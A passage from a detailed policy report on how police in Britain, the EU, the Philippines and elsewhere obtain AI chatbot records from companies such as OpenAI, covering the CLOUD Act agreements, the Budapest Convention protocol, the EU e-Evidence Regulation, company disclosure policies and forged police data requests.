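The agreement could help Australian police in cases like the Sydney prosecution over court documents, provided that the offence is serious enough and the suspect is not American. But they have made little use of it. In June 2025 Richard Salgado, who used to run Google's law enforcement department, told Congress that the Australian agreement "seems not to be fully operational". He based this on the companies' transparency reports, which showed far fewer Australian requests than British ones (*Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, 2025).

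### Twenty thousand orders, and 37 for use in court

The best figures on the British agreement come from a report that the Justice Department sent to Congress when it renewed the certification in November 2024. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) reviews them. By October 2024, two years after the agreement came into force, British authorities had sent American companies 20,142 requests. They made 20,105 (99.8%) under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's main surveillance law, and most of those were interception warrants. The other 37 were overseas production orders, which are court orders for stored data. American authorities sent British companies 63 requests, all but one for stored data.

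The figure of 20,105 covers more than live wiretaps, though Appleton cites it as proof that such agreements lead to "surveillance scale" access. British law defines interception broadly. According to Deedman and Propp (2025), in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*, an interception warrant can also cover messages already stored on a company's system, and some British agencies have no other way to get stored content from an American company. The figure also includes notices for communications data, the British term for records such as who contacted whom and when. Nobody outside the two governments and the companies can tell from the published figures how many people had their conversations monitored live.

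Except in unusual circumstances, British prosecutors may not use intercepted material as evidence in a criminal trial. An interception warrant for the scammer's chats might lead the detective in Leeds to him, but to show the chats to a jury she would normally need an overseas production order. Britain sent only 37 of those orders in two years. According to Deedman and Propp, the British government expects many more as police, prosecutors and judges learn the procedure, possibly enough to eventually outnumber requests under the Investigatory Powers Act. Meanwhile, Britain kept sending requests for mutual legal assistance at the same rate as before, so the agreement has done almost nothing to shorten the queue in Washington, which was one of its aims.

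Britain credits the agreement with directly helping its police to make 368 arrests, recover £5 million and identify 41 threats to life between January and June 2024. These are Britain's own figures, and the report doesn't give the number of requests that produced nothing. It also doesn't break the requests down by type of crime, so readers can't tell from it how much the agreement has helped with fraud.

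American police have had less to gain from the agreement with Britain, because most British providers are phone companies whose customers live in Britain, and the agreement doesn't let American police target people there. Even so, the Justice Department told Congress that data from British providers had helped investigate fraud, money laundering and extortion, among other crimes.

Some of the British companies were reluctant to answer because they feared disclosure would break data protection law. Deedman and Propp report that some would rather have a British legal duty to comply, which would justify handing over customers' data more clearly than their own decision to cooperate. They are unlikely to get one, since the agreements leave it to the country issuing the order to compel compliance. The Justice Department also complained that a British authority had been slow to let it pass data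 from British companies to other countries.

### Weaker checks and no remedy

The agreements remove the step in mutual legal assistance where an American judge decides whether there is probable cause. Foreign governments can seek data "without individualized review by the U.S. government", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. Critics object that the new standard is lower. British officials must show that an interception is necessary and proportionate. Deedman and Propp accept that this test differs from probable cause, but say it is meant to have the same effect.

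The British system is stricter than some critics say. An interception warrant normally needs the approval of a minister and of a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, though Appleton claims that Britain gets its data "without individualized judicial authorization". The more serious weakness is in section 2523, which lets a country delay independent review until someone tries to enforce the order. If a company complies at once, there may never be a review. A future partner could therefore meet the review requirement with much weaker checks than Britain's.

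Supporters can reasonably ask why an American judge should have to approve an investigation of a British suspect accused of defrauding a British pensioner. Their argument is good when everyone involved is British, but less convincing for a trafficked worker in Poipet who is neither American nor British and whose chats might end up in a British police file. Salgado suggests a compromise: foreign governments would notify the US government whenever they sent an order, and the US might have a short period to object. He takes the idea from the EU, where the authorities of the company's host country get ten days in some cases.

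Canadians have made the opposite complaint, that American standards are too low. American courts generally hold that people lose constitutional privacy protection for records they give to a company. Canada's Supreme Court rejected that doctrine, and ruled in 2014 and 2024 that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in electronic data held by service providers. Appleton argues that an agreement would let American police obtain Canadians' data on grounds that would be unconstitutional in Canada.

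The agreements also give people no right to challenge police orders for their data. Appleton borrows the phrase "remedial no-man's land" for this. National law still applies, so a British suspect can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that deals with surveillance, or contest the evidence at trial. The company can also object on the user's behalf. But the suspect may not know about the order, because British law often forbids the company to tell them. The company may also not spot a problem with the order if all it has is an account name and a legal form.

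### Britain's demand to Apple

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted iPhone backups. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple offers an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that encrypts backups so that Apple cannot read them. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain later that month and challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed.

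Section 2523 bars agreements from creating "any obligation that providers be capable of decrypting data". In its report to Congress, the Justice Department said that British technical capability notices, which can require that capability, take effect under British law alone and so do not conflict with the agreement. That is probably a correct reading of the text. But if Apple had complied with such a notice, Britain could have used the agreement to collect the decrypted backups without going through an American court. Salgado objects that the agreement makes the backups worth demanding, whichever law the demand is made under.

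Members of both parties in Congress were angry. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard called the demand an "egregious" violation of Americans' rights. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) asked for copies of every such notice that the Justice Department held. Andy Biggs, the Republican who chaired a House hearing on the subject in June, said that if the agreement was not working as intended, the United States should use its 30-day termination clause and renegotiate, according to Privacy Daily's *Raskin, Biggs Ask DOJ to Protect US Encryption Against UK Orders* (2025). Deedman and Propp pointed to a milder option, a clause that lets either side stop applying the agreement to one category of order.

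In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new one, this time limited to British users. The CLOUD Act agreement between the two countries remained in force.

Unlike Apple, AI companies can generally read the chats on their servers, so they can produce them without breaking encryption. They have more reason to worry about a related power in Britain's amended Investigatory Powers Act. The Home Secretary can secretly require a company to tell the government before it makes changes that might affect surveillance, including changes to how long it keeps users' data. If OpenAI were under such a requirement, it might have to tell the Home Office before cutting its 30-day deletion period to a week. Salgado warned Congress that the government could then use its other powers to block such a change.

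### Stalled talks with Canada and the European Union

By early December 2026 the United States had not announced a third agreement. It had been negotiating with Canada since March 2022 and with the EU, on and off, since 2019. In March 2026 Daskal described both sets of talks as stalled.

DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop where officials, lawyers and company representatives said the EU talks were well advanced before the American administration changed in 2025, and have since frozen for political reasons. They mentioned President Trump's demands for Greenland and arguments over European regulation of online platforms. A meeting of European and American justice ministers, planned for late June, disappeared from the public calendar without explanation. DFRLab attributes the delay more to a lack of American interest than to European doubts. Microsoft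 helped fund the paper, had representatives at the workshop and would benefit from an agreement, but Daskal also says the talks had stalled.

An EU agreement also faces legal problems, though the workshop participants thought these were solvable. The EU does not want data from its territory to lead to a death sentence, and it wants stronger data protection than the British agreement provides. It is not asking for live interception, which should make an agreement easier. After the Apple dispute, the US government will want to know which EU member states can order companies to decrypt data. Section 2523 also refers to agreements with a "foreign government", and the EU is not obviously one. Until there is an agreement, American companies may face European orders for content that the SCA forbids them to disclose.

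In Canada, much of the opposition is about the United States itself. Citizen Lab's *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025) argued that Canada should not give American police direct access to Canadians' data while the president was openly hostile to the country. Appleton wants Canada to suspend the talks and spend more on mutual legal assistance instead. That would keep Canadian judges involved, but hiring more staff in Canada wouldn't fix the delays that trouble Canadian detectives, which are mostly in Washington.

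Daskal's 2026 paper proposes three changes to the Act. Congress would explicitly allow agreements with bodies such as the EU and encourage the government to make more of them. It would bar partner countries from using an agreement to support demands for decryption or other weakening of security. It would also write into law a Justice Department policy meant to leave businesses in control of their own data, so that an FBI agent who wanted an employee's work chats would normally ask the employer before going to the AI company. Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill, the *Global Trust in American Online Services Act*, would also change the conditions for agreements.

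The British experience suggests that an agreement would not solve the whole problem. One participant in the May workshop called the British agreement heavily used and highly valuable, but said it was not the "silver bullet" that people had expected during the negotiations. Limits that looked minor on paper, including the restrictions on investigating the other country's people, had become harder to deal with in practice. France and Canada have no such agreement, so their police still depend on mutual legal assistance.

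## 2022 to 2026: European rules for sending orders straight to companies

Two newer sets of rules are meant to let police send orders straight to a foreign company without an agreement like Britain's. A protocol to the Budapest Convention would let them order subscriber information, but it is not yet in force. An EU regulation that began to apply on 18 August 2026 also covers content, although an American company may be unable to obey it without breaking American law.

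### The Second Additional Protocol

The Budapest Convention left a company's home country free to ignore foreign orders for subscriber information. The Second Additional Protocol, which opened for signature on 12 May 2022, is meant to change that. Article 7 (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2022) requires each party to let its authorities send orders for subscriber information directly to providers in other parties' territory, and to make it lawful for its own providers to respond.

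Police cannot use Article 7 to get chats, because the Convention's definition of subscriber information excludes content. It also excludes traffic data, meaning records of when and how someone used a service. Police could use an Article 7 order to get the name and payment details behind a "Klub Romantis" account, but not the prompts. A party may also exclude identifiers such as IP addresses if disclosing them in this way would conflict with basic principles of its law.

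If the company refuses, or doesn't answer within 30 days or any longer period set in the order, police can enforce the order only through Article 8 or another form of mutual legal assistance. Where both countries are parties to the Protocol, a fine like the one Belgium imposed on Yahoo would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

A party may also require notice of orders sent to providers on its territory. It can then tell a company not to answer, for example because disclosure would harm a domestic investigation. Hungary and Costa Rica require notice of every order, according to Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Japan has opted out of Article 7 altogether.

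#### Orders through governments, and emergencies

Under Article 8, police send their order to the other government, which compels the provider to comply. Orders can cover subscriber information and traffic data, though a party may exclude traffic data. The receiving government must make reasonable efforts to serve the provider within 45 days of getting a complete request. It must then give the provider no more than 20 days to produce subscriber information, or 45 days for traffic data. The process should therefore take two or three months, compared with the ten months usually quoted for mutual legal assistance. The receiving government can refuse on the Convention's ordinary grounds.

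The Protocol helps police obtain chats mainly in emergencies. Under Article 9, the Convention's 24-hour contact points can ask each other for any stored data, including content, without a formal request for mutual legal assistance. Article 10 speeds up formal requests and requires each party to have someone available day and night to handle them. An emergency is a "significant and imminent risk to the life or safety" of a person, so losing savings does not qualify, as is also the case under American law.

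Article 13 repeats the Convention's general requirement that national law protect human rights. Article 14 has much more detailed rules on personal data. Police may not use the data for an incompatible purpose or keep it longer than necessary, and they need permission before passing it to a third country. People have a limited right to see and correct data about themselves, and each party must have an independent oversight body. One party can suspend transfers to another if it has substantial evidence of a systematic or material breach. Two countries can replace these rules with a different data protection agreement, so protection may vary between pairs of countries.

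#### One ratification short

The Protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, Hungary in February 2026, and Costa Rica on 15 April 2026, as the Council of Europe announced in *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). In November 2026, the Council of Europe's web page on the treaty, *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, still listed four ratifications among 52 signatories. The Protocol takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot be in force before 2027.

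The United States signed the Protocol on the first day but has not ratified it. Ratification would change little for companies that already give foreign police account records voluntarily. It would matter more when a company refuses, because the American government would then have to give effect to orders under Article 8. The Philippines belongs to the Convention but has not signed the Protocol, so it would not yet help the detective in Manila.

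### The EU's production and preservation orders

The EU has gone further among its own members with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation. It lets a judge or prosecutor in one member state order a provider in another to hand over or preserve data, wherever the data is stored. A companion directive requires providers to name an office or legal representative in the EU to receive the orders. ZwillGen, a law firm, advises American providers that a European authority may now be able to compel them through that office or representative without going through another government.

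The Regulation applies in every member state except Denmark. Ireland chose to take part, which matters to AI companies because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin and has its own policy for requests from European police.

Suppose an investigating judge in Lyon is looking into a romance scam against a pensioner. She knows the email address behind the scammer's ChatGPT account, and bank records suggest that he lives in Spain. To find out who holds the account, she can order subscriber data, which includes names and payment details. The same rules apply to IP addresses if she wants them only to identify the user. A prosecutor could also issue this order, which is available for any crime, however minor.

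The European Parliament and Council (2023) set stricter conditions for ordering content and other traffic data, such as a full login history. A judge or court must issue or approve the order, and the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Fraud carries up to five years in France, so the judge in Lyon can order the chats if she shows that the order is necessary and proportionate, and if French law allows a similar order in a domestic case.

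#### Payment fraud

Some crimes are exempt from the three-year threshold. They include terrorism, as well as hacking, child sexual abuse offences and non-cash payment fraud committed at least partly through an information system. The fraud offences are those in a 2019 directive, such as the use of stolen card details. According to the Regulation's preamble, these crimes are exempt because the evidence is often only electronic and disappears quickly, and because many small losses can add up to serious damage.

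This exemption does not cover all online fraud. If the scammer persuaded the pensioner to make a bank transfer himself, without stealing his card or tampering with any data, the 2019 directive probably doesn't apply. The judge would then rely on the three-year threshold, which the case meets anyway. The exemption will matter more in countries with lower maximum sentences for card fraud.

#### Ten days, or eight hours

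The company must preserve the data as soon as the order arrives and produce it within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. An emergency again means only a threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, including a threat that results from an attack on critical infrastructure.

The company normally receives a certificate instead of the order. The certificate identifies the account, the data and the crime, but leaves out the summary of the case and the judge's reasons for thinking the order necessary and proportionate. OpenAI could therefore notice a wrong account name, but would struggle to tell whether the judge had good grounds for suspicion.

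Police would also find it difficult to use a production order for a reverse prompt search. An order meant only to identify a user doesn't have to name him, so police could argue that quoting an unusual prompt is enough. But the Regulation defines the data available for that purpose as IP addresses and similar technical records, and the form asks for details such as an email address or login name, though it also has a box marked "Other". A company could reasonably object that searching everyone's chats for a phrase is a different kind of request.

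When a business has built its own product on an AI model, police must normally go to that business, because it decides how its customers' data is used. They can go directly to the AI company if approaching the business might harm the investigation. This would apply if scammers had built the product, as with the automated chats in "Date Bait".

A suspect or his lawyer can also ask the authorities to issue an order. This could help a defendant who thinks the rest of a conversation shows he acted innocently.

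A production order covers only data that the company holds when the order arrives. It cannot require live interception or decryption.

The judge can issue a preservation order for any crime. It lasts 60 days, and she can extend it by 30. If she confirms within that time that she has issued a request for the data, the company must keep the data for as long as it takes to produce it. That request can be for mutual legal assistance, so she could have the chats kept throughout a ten-month wait for Washington to respond.

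### Notifying the other state

Governments and the European Parliament argued for years about whether the provider's host country should be able to block an order. *The Use of Electronic Evidence*, an article in the law journal eucrim, lists this among the most contentious points in the negotiations and reports that the Parliament proposed 841 amendments.

Under the final compromise, the judge must notify the host country when she orders content or traffic data, unless she wants the traffic data only to identify the user. She can skip the notice if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the crime took place in her own country and that the user lives there. In the Lyon case, the victim lives in France, which is a good reason to treat the crime as French, but the suspect seems to live in Spain. She must therefore notify Ireland, assuming that OpenAI receives its orders there. She would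 also have to do so if she had no idea where the user lived, so most cross-border fraud cases will require notice.

The Irish authority has ten days to object, and the company must wait unless Ireland clears the order sooner. There are four grounds for refusal:

- The data is protected by a privilege or immunity, such as lawyer-client privilege, or by rules on press freedom.
- In exceptional situations, there is specific evidence that the order would cause a "manifest breach" of a fundamental right.
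- The order would violate the rule against trying someone twice for the same crime.
- The conduct is not a crime in Ireland. This ground is not available for certain listed categories of crime if they carry at least three years in the country issuing the order.

In an emergency, the company hands over the data within eight hours, and Ireland has 96 hours to object. If Ireland objects, the French authorities must delete the data or restrict its use.

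Spain gets no notice, even though the suspect lives there. Its authorities may know much more about him than Ireland's do, for example that he is a journalist or has already stood trial for the same fraud. Ireland may have to assess many orders about people with no connection to the country. If it does nothing for ten days, the company must produce the data.

If OpenAI refused without an acceptable reason, the judge could ask Ireland to enforce the order. Member states must allow fines of up to 2% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €200 million, far more than Belgium fined Yahoo.

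### Does the Regulation cover chatbots?

The Regulation does not mention chatbots, so whether it covers them depends on its definition of a service provider. The definition includes email, messaging and internet telephone services. It also includes other online services that let users communicate with each other, or that "store or otherwise process data on behalf of the users" if storage is "a defining component of the service".

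ChatGPT certainly processes data for its users. The preamble describes processing as "the creation or manipulation of data", and ChatGPT writes text and makes images on request. It is harder to decide whether storage is a defining component of the service, which the preamble explains as "an essential part" of it. Storage seems to be essential, because ChatGPT saves chats, files and memories, and many people return to the same chat for weeks. The service would be much less useful to them if it forgot everything.

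OpenAI could reply that people come to ChatGPT for answers, and that the chat history is a convenience. Temporary chats work without a lasting history. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, concludes that an ordinary web shop may fall outside the Regulation because the data it stores is usually just a by-product of the sale, but warns that the test is unclear. OpenAI could also point to the preamble, which excludes services whose users can communicate "only with the service provider". However, that phrase makes most sense as explaining the part of the definition about communication between users. If it excluded every service without such communication, it would also exclude simple cloud storage, which the Regulation is plainly meant to cover.

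The consumer version of ChatGPT is probably covered. The case is weaker for the API, where OpenAI keeps logs only briefly, and weakest for customers with zero data retention. A company that offers both chatbots and email, as Google does, is a service provider because of the email. But police can order only data that belongs to a covered service, so this doesn't settle whether they can get its chatbot records.

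No procedure exists for telling a provider that the Regulation covers it, according to *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026), a guide that does not discuss AI services. A company may first learn that a member state considers it covered when an order arrives. It can then object to enforcement on the ground that its service falls outside the Regulation, and a court may have to decide.

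#### Scammers outside the EU

A second problem arises if the scammer is in Cambodia instead of Spain. An order can cover only data relating to services "offered in the Union". ChatGPT is offered there, so on one reading the judge can order the chats of any ChatGPT user. But the preamble limits access to data about services offered "to the user in the Union", which suggests that the judge can't order the scammer's chats if he has only ever used ChatGPT in Cambodia.

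Other parts of the Regulation support a broader reading. The preamble discusses ransomware attacks launched from an unknown place, and the procedure for conflicts with foreign law requires courts to consider where the user is and where they live. The drafters evidently expected some orders to concern people outside the EU. If courts still adopt the narrow reading, the Regulation will be little help against the Cambodian scam compounds.

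#### The start in August 2026

The Regulation applied automatically from 18 August, but the directive on company representatives required member states to pass their own laws by 18 February. Salgado and colleagues found in the summer that many had not done so. A judge might therefore be able to issue an order but not know where to send it. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-Evidence package* reports that Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, had also identified problems with notifications, deadlines and differences between national systems.

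Member states must now record the number of orders they issue, the number that companies fulfil and how long the data takes to arrive. The European Commission must publish the totals every year, but its first report is not due until June 2028. Companies can choose whether to publish their own counts. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to report on official orders.

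### When an EU order conflicts with American law

An order for account records should not conflict with the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which already allows companies to disclose them. The Regulation requires companies to do so within ten days. But if the SCA covers chatbots, it forbids an American company to disclose chats on a French judge's order, and the company could be fined under the Regulation for withholding them.

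Under Article 17, the company then has ten days to send a "reasoned objection" explaining which foreign law applies and why it forbids disclosure. It cannot object solely because the data is stored in the United States, or because American law has no similar kind of order. If the judge still wants the chats, she must ask the competent French court to review the order. The company doesn't have to produce the chats during the review, but it must preserve them.

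The court first decides whether American law applies to the case and prohibits disclosure. Lawyers could dispute both points, such as whether the SCA covers chatbots or applies to chats that OpenAI's Irish company controls. If the court finds no conflict, it must uphold the order.

If there is a conflict, the court weighs the two countries' interests. It must give particular weight to the interests that the American law protects, including fundamental rights and national security, and to how closely the criminal case is tied to each country. It also considers the company's links with the United States, the seriousness of the crime, the need for speed and the penalties the company might face. The court can ask the American authorities for information, but they cannot veto its decision.

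The Lyon judge would have a strong case. The victim is French, the suspect appears to live in Spain, and the only obvious American connection is the company. The court must take the SCA's privacy protections seriously, but the United States has little interest in shielding a man in Spain from a French fraud investigation. If the suspect were an American living in Texas, the court would have a much better reason to lift the order. In that case, the judge could have the chats preserved while she sought them through mutual legal assistance.

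If the court upholds the order, the company must comply or it may be fined. Complying in good faith protects it from claims by its users in EU courts, but not from a lawsuit in the United States. An EU–US agreement under the CLOUD Act could remove the risk of a US lawsuit, but the talks have stalled.

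## 2023 to 2026: the rules AI companies set for foreign police

American law lets a company give foreign police a scammer's name and card number but doesn't require it to, so what the police get depends heavily on the company's policy. The usual approach is older than the AI companies. Google (2010) told foreign police that it might accept an order from a judge in their own country for basic subscriber information and recent IP logs, but that requests for content should go through a treaty or letters rogatory.

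OpenAI (2026) sets out its rules for police and other government agencies in a four-page policy that took effect on 1 January. The company does not appear to have published a later version, and in November its *Trust & transparency* page still directed agencies to the same portal.

### From Manila to OpenAI

A detective in Manila who wants to identify a ChatGPT account holder has to use Kodex, a portal through which many technology companies receive police requests. She signs in, picks OpenAI from a list of organisations and chooses "User Data" instead of "Content Removal", according to instructions OpenAI wrote for Brazilian authorities before Brazil's 2026 elections. A victim who wants to sue a scammer cannot use Kodex. In April, OpenAI (2026) published a separate procedure for civil cases.

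The detective must also work out which OpenAI company to address. OpenAI Ireland serves users who live in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. Most other users are customers of an American company, OpenAI OpCo, which the policy calls "OpenAI US". If the scammer lives in Cambodia, for example, the request goes to OpenAI US. She may not know where he lives, since that is one of the things she is trying to find out. The policy has no procedure for this, but both companies use the same portal, so a mistake should be easy to correct.

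OpenAI requires an order to name the officer responsible and give that person's contact details. The order must also specify the categories of records, the period they cover and a deadline, and identify the account "unambiguously". These requirements formally apply only to American and Irish police, but OpenAI could hardly process an order from another country without the same details. A detective who has only the text of a scam message, and wants OpenAI to find whoever prompted ChatGPT to write it, would struggle to identify the account that way.

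OpenAI also promises to preserve data for 90 days when it receives a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks. It makes this promise to government agencies in general, although the American statute it cites obliges companies to act only for American ones. On an ordinary reading, a foreign detective gets the same 180 days as the FBI. A typical treaty request takes longer than that, so she would be wise to use the Budapest Convention's 24-hour network as well. OpenAI Ireland sets no period and says only that it will follow Irish and EU law.

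The previous version of the policy, from July 2024, is very similar, and its clause on foreign orders to OpenAI US is the same. OpenAI has since changed the policy's title from "Law Enforcement" to "Government" and strengthened its promise to tell users about requests. It has also dropped a warning that it might charge for "burdensome or novel requests", though it still reserves the right to recover its costs.

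### What "may" leaves to the company

Under that clause, OpenAI US "may disclose user data" in response to a foreign order "in some cases". The order must be one that a company in the requesting country would have to obey. Disclosure must also be consistent with US law, international human rights law and norms, and OpenAI's terms, policies and principles. In all other cases, foreign police must use a treaty, letters rogatory, a CLOUD Act agreement or another channel between governments.

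Under the first condition, a police letter is not enough if a local company could ignore it. In the Philippines, the cybercrime law requires a court warrant even for subscriber information, so the detective needs one before she contacts OpenAI. In a country where any police inspector can demand a customer's name, the inspector's signature would be enough. OpenAI sets no minimum standard of proof, so users in some countries have much less protection than users in others.

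The condition on US law rules out most requests for chats because of the Stored Communications Act (SCA), so in practice the clause mostly concerns names, payment details and login records. But the clause refers to "user data" without distinguishing content from other data, and the policy's warrant requirement for content appears only in the part about American police. If courts decide that the SCA does not cover chatbots, the clause as written would allow OpenAI to send chats straight to foreign police, subject only to the human rights condition and the company's own policies.

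Even an order that meets every condition does not entitle the detective to an answer. The policy does not specify which cases are the "some cases", how long a decision takes or whether police can appeal. Two police forces with equally good orders could get different answers, and neither would have grounds for complaint. OpenAI has good reasons to keep this freedom. Promising to answer every valid order would commit it to obeying courts it has reason to distrust, while refusing them all might leave a detective waiting ten months for a name. Microsoft says that national laws and agreed human rights standards should set the limits, "not the discretion of any company". For account records, however, American law leaves the decision to the company.

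### Screening for human rights

Police in a country that imprisons people for insulting its king might have a valid order for the name behind a ChatGPT account used to write a satirical poem. An American judge would almost certainly refuse a warrant for the chats, but a direct request for the name never reaches an American judge, so the human rights condition may be the poet's only protection.

OpenAI does not explain which norms it applies or how it checks requests against them. Google answers foreign requests only if they satisfy the principles of the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies work with human rights groups, academics and investors. Meta's *Information for law enforcement authorities* cites the company's membership of the same group and promises a "careful review" of every request against international standards. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer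 Data Report* refers to the company's own human rights statement, but the check it describes is whether police followed their own country's law. That could catch an officer acting without authority, but it would not help the poet, because the problem in that case is the law itself.

Reviewers also need to know what the case is about. OpenAI's list of required details does not include the crime or the facts, except in emergencies. The order will often name the crime, but the charge can be misleading. In 2022 a Russian court convicted the opposition leader Alexei Navalny of fraud. An employee in California who had only a court order for a "fraud" suspect's account records would struggle to tell a case like Navalny's from a romance scam.

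Some companies also ask police about the investigation itself. On its *Law Enforcement Requests* page, Anthropic tells police to describe their inquiry. SpaceXSI, the former xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asks how the information relates to the investigation. Neither company mentions human rights in its published rules for police, so it is unclear what they would do if an answer raised human rights concerns.

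### OpenAI Ireland and European orders

OpenAI Ireland requires a judge's approval before it gives Irish police any data, even a name, which American police can get from OpenAI with only a subpoena. The policy says that police from other countries "must" go through their governments, but also that OpenAI Ireland may answer some foreign orders directly. Its conditions for doing so are much like those of OpenAI US, with Irish and EU law in place of American law. In both the 2024 and 2026 versions, one condition mistakenly refers to the principles of "OpenAI IrelandUS", which suggests that OpenAI adapted the Irish rules from the American ones.

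The policy does not mention the EU's e-Evidence Regulation. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, the judge in Lyon can send her order directly, regardless of the policy's rules on going through governments. The detective in Manila has no such power. If her suspect lives in Spain, she needs help from the Irish government or a voluntary answer from OpenAI Ireland.

### How the other companies compare

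Google's rules are the closest to OpenAI's. A foreign request must be consistent with the human rights principles, American law, the law of the requesting country and Google's own policies. Google also uses an Irish company to provide most of its services in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. This policy has no separate rules for Google's chatbot, Gemini.

Microsoft is stricter in one way, because it discloses data only when "legally compelled". It answers governments in countries where it "is located", and it asks for a warrant "or its local equivalent" for content. A foreign detective's local search warrant does not lift the SCA's bar on disclosing content, though Microsoft's wording might suggest otherwise.

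Meta warns that foreign police may need a treaty request or letters rogatory to obtain content. It wrote its guidelines for Facebook and Instagram, and they do not mention conversations with its AI assistant.

Anthropic requires "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant, but doesn't say whether a Philippine court order would count. It evidently expects foreign requests, since it asks for the agency's country in its instructions. In its report on requests from the second half of 2025, Anthropic classes prompts and answers as content and gives an American search warrant as an example of how police can request them. SpaceXSI accepts a "subpoena, court order, or warrant" but doesn't say which one the police need to get chats.

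Mistral AI, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, is outside this American pattern. The version of Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect that November had no rules for police requests beyond a statement that the company may share data with "competent courts". French police can rely on French law, and police elsewhere in the EU may be able to use the e-Evidence Regulation. The policy's retention periods affect what police can get if they ask late. Mistral AI kept chats only until the user deleted them, but it kept names for five years after an account closed and connection records for a year.

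DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, keeps its users' data in China. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) may share data with police, other public authorities or copyright holders if it has a "good faith belief" that this is necessary. It doesn't promise to ask for a warrant. This broad wording is unlikely to help foreign police much, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. Unlike Chinese police, foreign police would have to ask the Chinese government for the data.

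| Company | Foreign orders it accepts | Warrant for chats | Notice to the user | Stated grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some that are valid and binding in the requesting country | Yes, for American police; Irish police need a judge's order | Before disclosure, with exceptions | Conflict with law, human rights norms or its own policies |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Gives a warrant as an example | Yes, with exceptions | Legally invalid, too broad or vague |
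| Google | Some that meet its four tests | Yes, for American police; Irish police need a judge's order | Before disclosure, with exceptions | Fails one of the tests or asks for too much |
| Microsoft | Those from countries where it "is located" | Yes, or the local equivalent | Before disclosure, with exceptions | Unsigned, wrong dates, too broad, outside the agency's powers and others |
| Meta | Some; content may need a treaty request | Yes, for American police | Before disclosure, with exceptions | Too broad or vague, or conflict with law or human rights standards |
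| SpaceXSI | Not stated | Not stated | No promise | Too broad or vague |
| Mistral AI (November 2025) | Not stated | Not stated | No promise | None |
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Not stated | No promise | None |

A company may have rules that it does not publish. SpaceXSI, for example, may well notify users, but it has not publicly promised to do so. If the SCA covers a service, it applies to the American provider whether or not the provider's policy mentions warrants.

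### When a business has the chats

If a suspect used an AI system through an employer, the employer may be the right party for police to ask. Anthropic generally tells police to contact its API or enterprise customer first. Microsoft always tries to redirect police to the customer, and Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* describes the same policy for Workplace, its product for employers. Under Mistral AI's privacy policy, a business customer is the party in control of the data. OpenAI's policy for police has no such rule.

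Redirection can help foreign police. If a bank in Manila has kept its employees' conversations with a chatbot, a Philippine court can order the bank to produce them, and the police need no treaty request. The bank may also have the only copy if it has a zero data retention agreement with the AI company.

Redirecting police to the business customer works badly when that business is itself the suspect, as with "Date Bait". Microsoft partly allows for this by making exceptions in "the most limited circumstances". In the second half of 2025, it received 190 requests for enterprise data and had to provide data in 94 of them.

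### Proving that the police are police

Some criminals pretend to be police to find out who holds an account. In 2022, hackers used compromised police credentials to trick technology companies into giving them user data, according to TechSpot. An FBI warning, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), reported growing interest in this method on criminal forums. Criminals were probably taking over American and foreign government email accounts and using them to send American companies false emergency requests.

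Emergency requests attract impostors because the company may answer without a court order and has little time to check. But impostors can also forge requests that follow slower procedures. In one case the FBI described in its warning, PayPal received a forged treaty request about a supposed child trafficking investigation and refused it. The FBI advised companies to treat urgency with some scepticism, look for signs of forgery and contact the agency if they had doubts. Foreign requests are harder to check, since an employee in California may never have seen a genuine order from a court in Surabaya and may not speak the local police's language.

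An official email address is the simplest check. Meta requires one for its online system, and Anthropic, which takes requests by email, asks police to supply one. This check is not enough by itself, because an impostor may be using a genuine address. Microsoft accepts requests only through a portal for agencies and officers it has vetted.

OpenAI relies on Kodex for much of this work. Kodex's *Requester verification* page describes identity and login checks that follow US government standards, and a search for suspicious behaviour across all the companies that use the service. Most officers pass automatically, and staff examine the risky cases. Kodex says it has verified 150,000 investigators from 15,000 agencies and blocked thousands of impostors. These are the vendor's own figures, and they do not show how many impostors got through.

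Some have evidently got through. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* described screenshots from a compromised Kodex account that showed several large companies available to receive requests. In February 2026, someone was offering to sell access to Kodex, according to Miller-Osborn (2026) in *Cyber Intel Brief*. One stolen account on a shared portal may let a criminal contact many companies, but Kodex can block the account for all of them at once, which is an advantage over separate inboxes.

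### Telling the user

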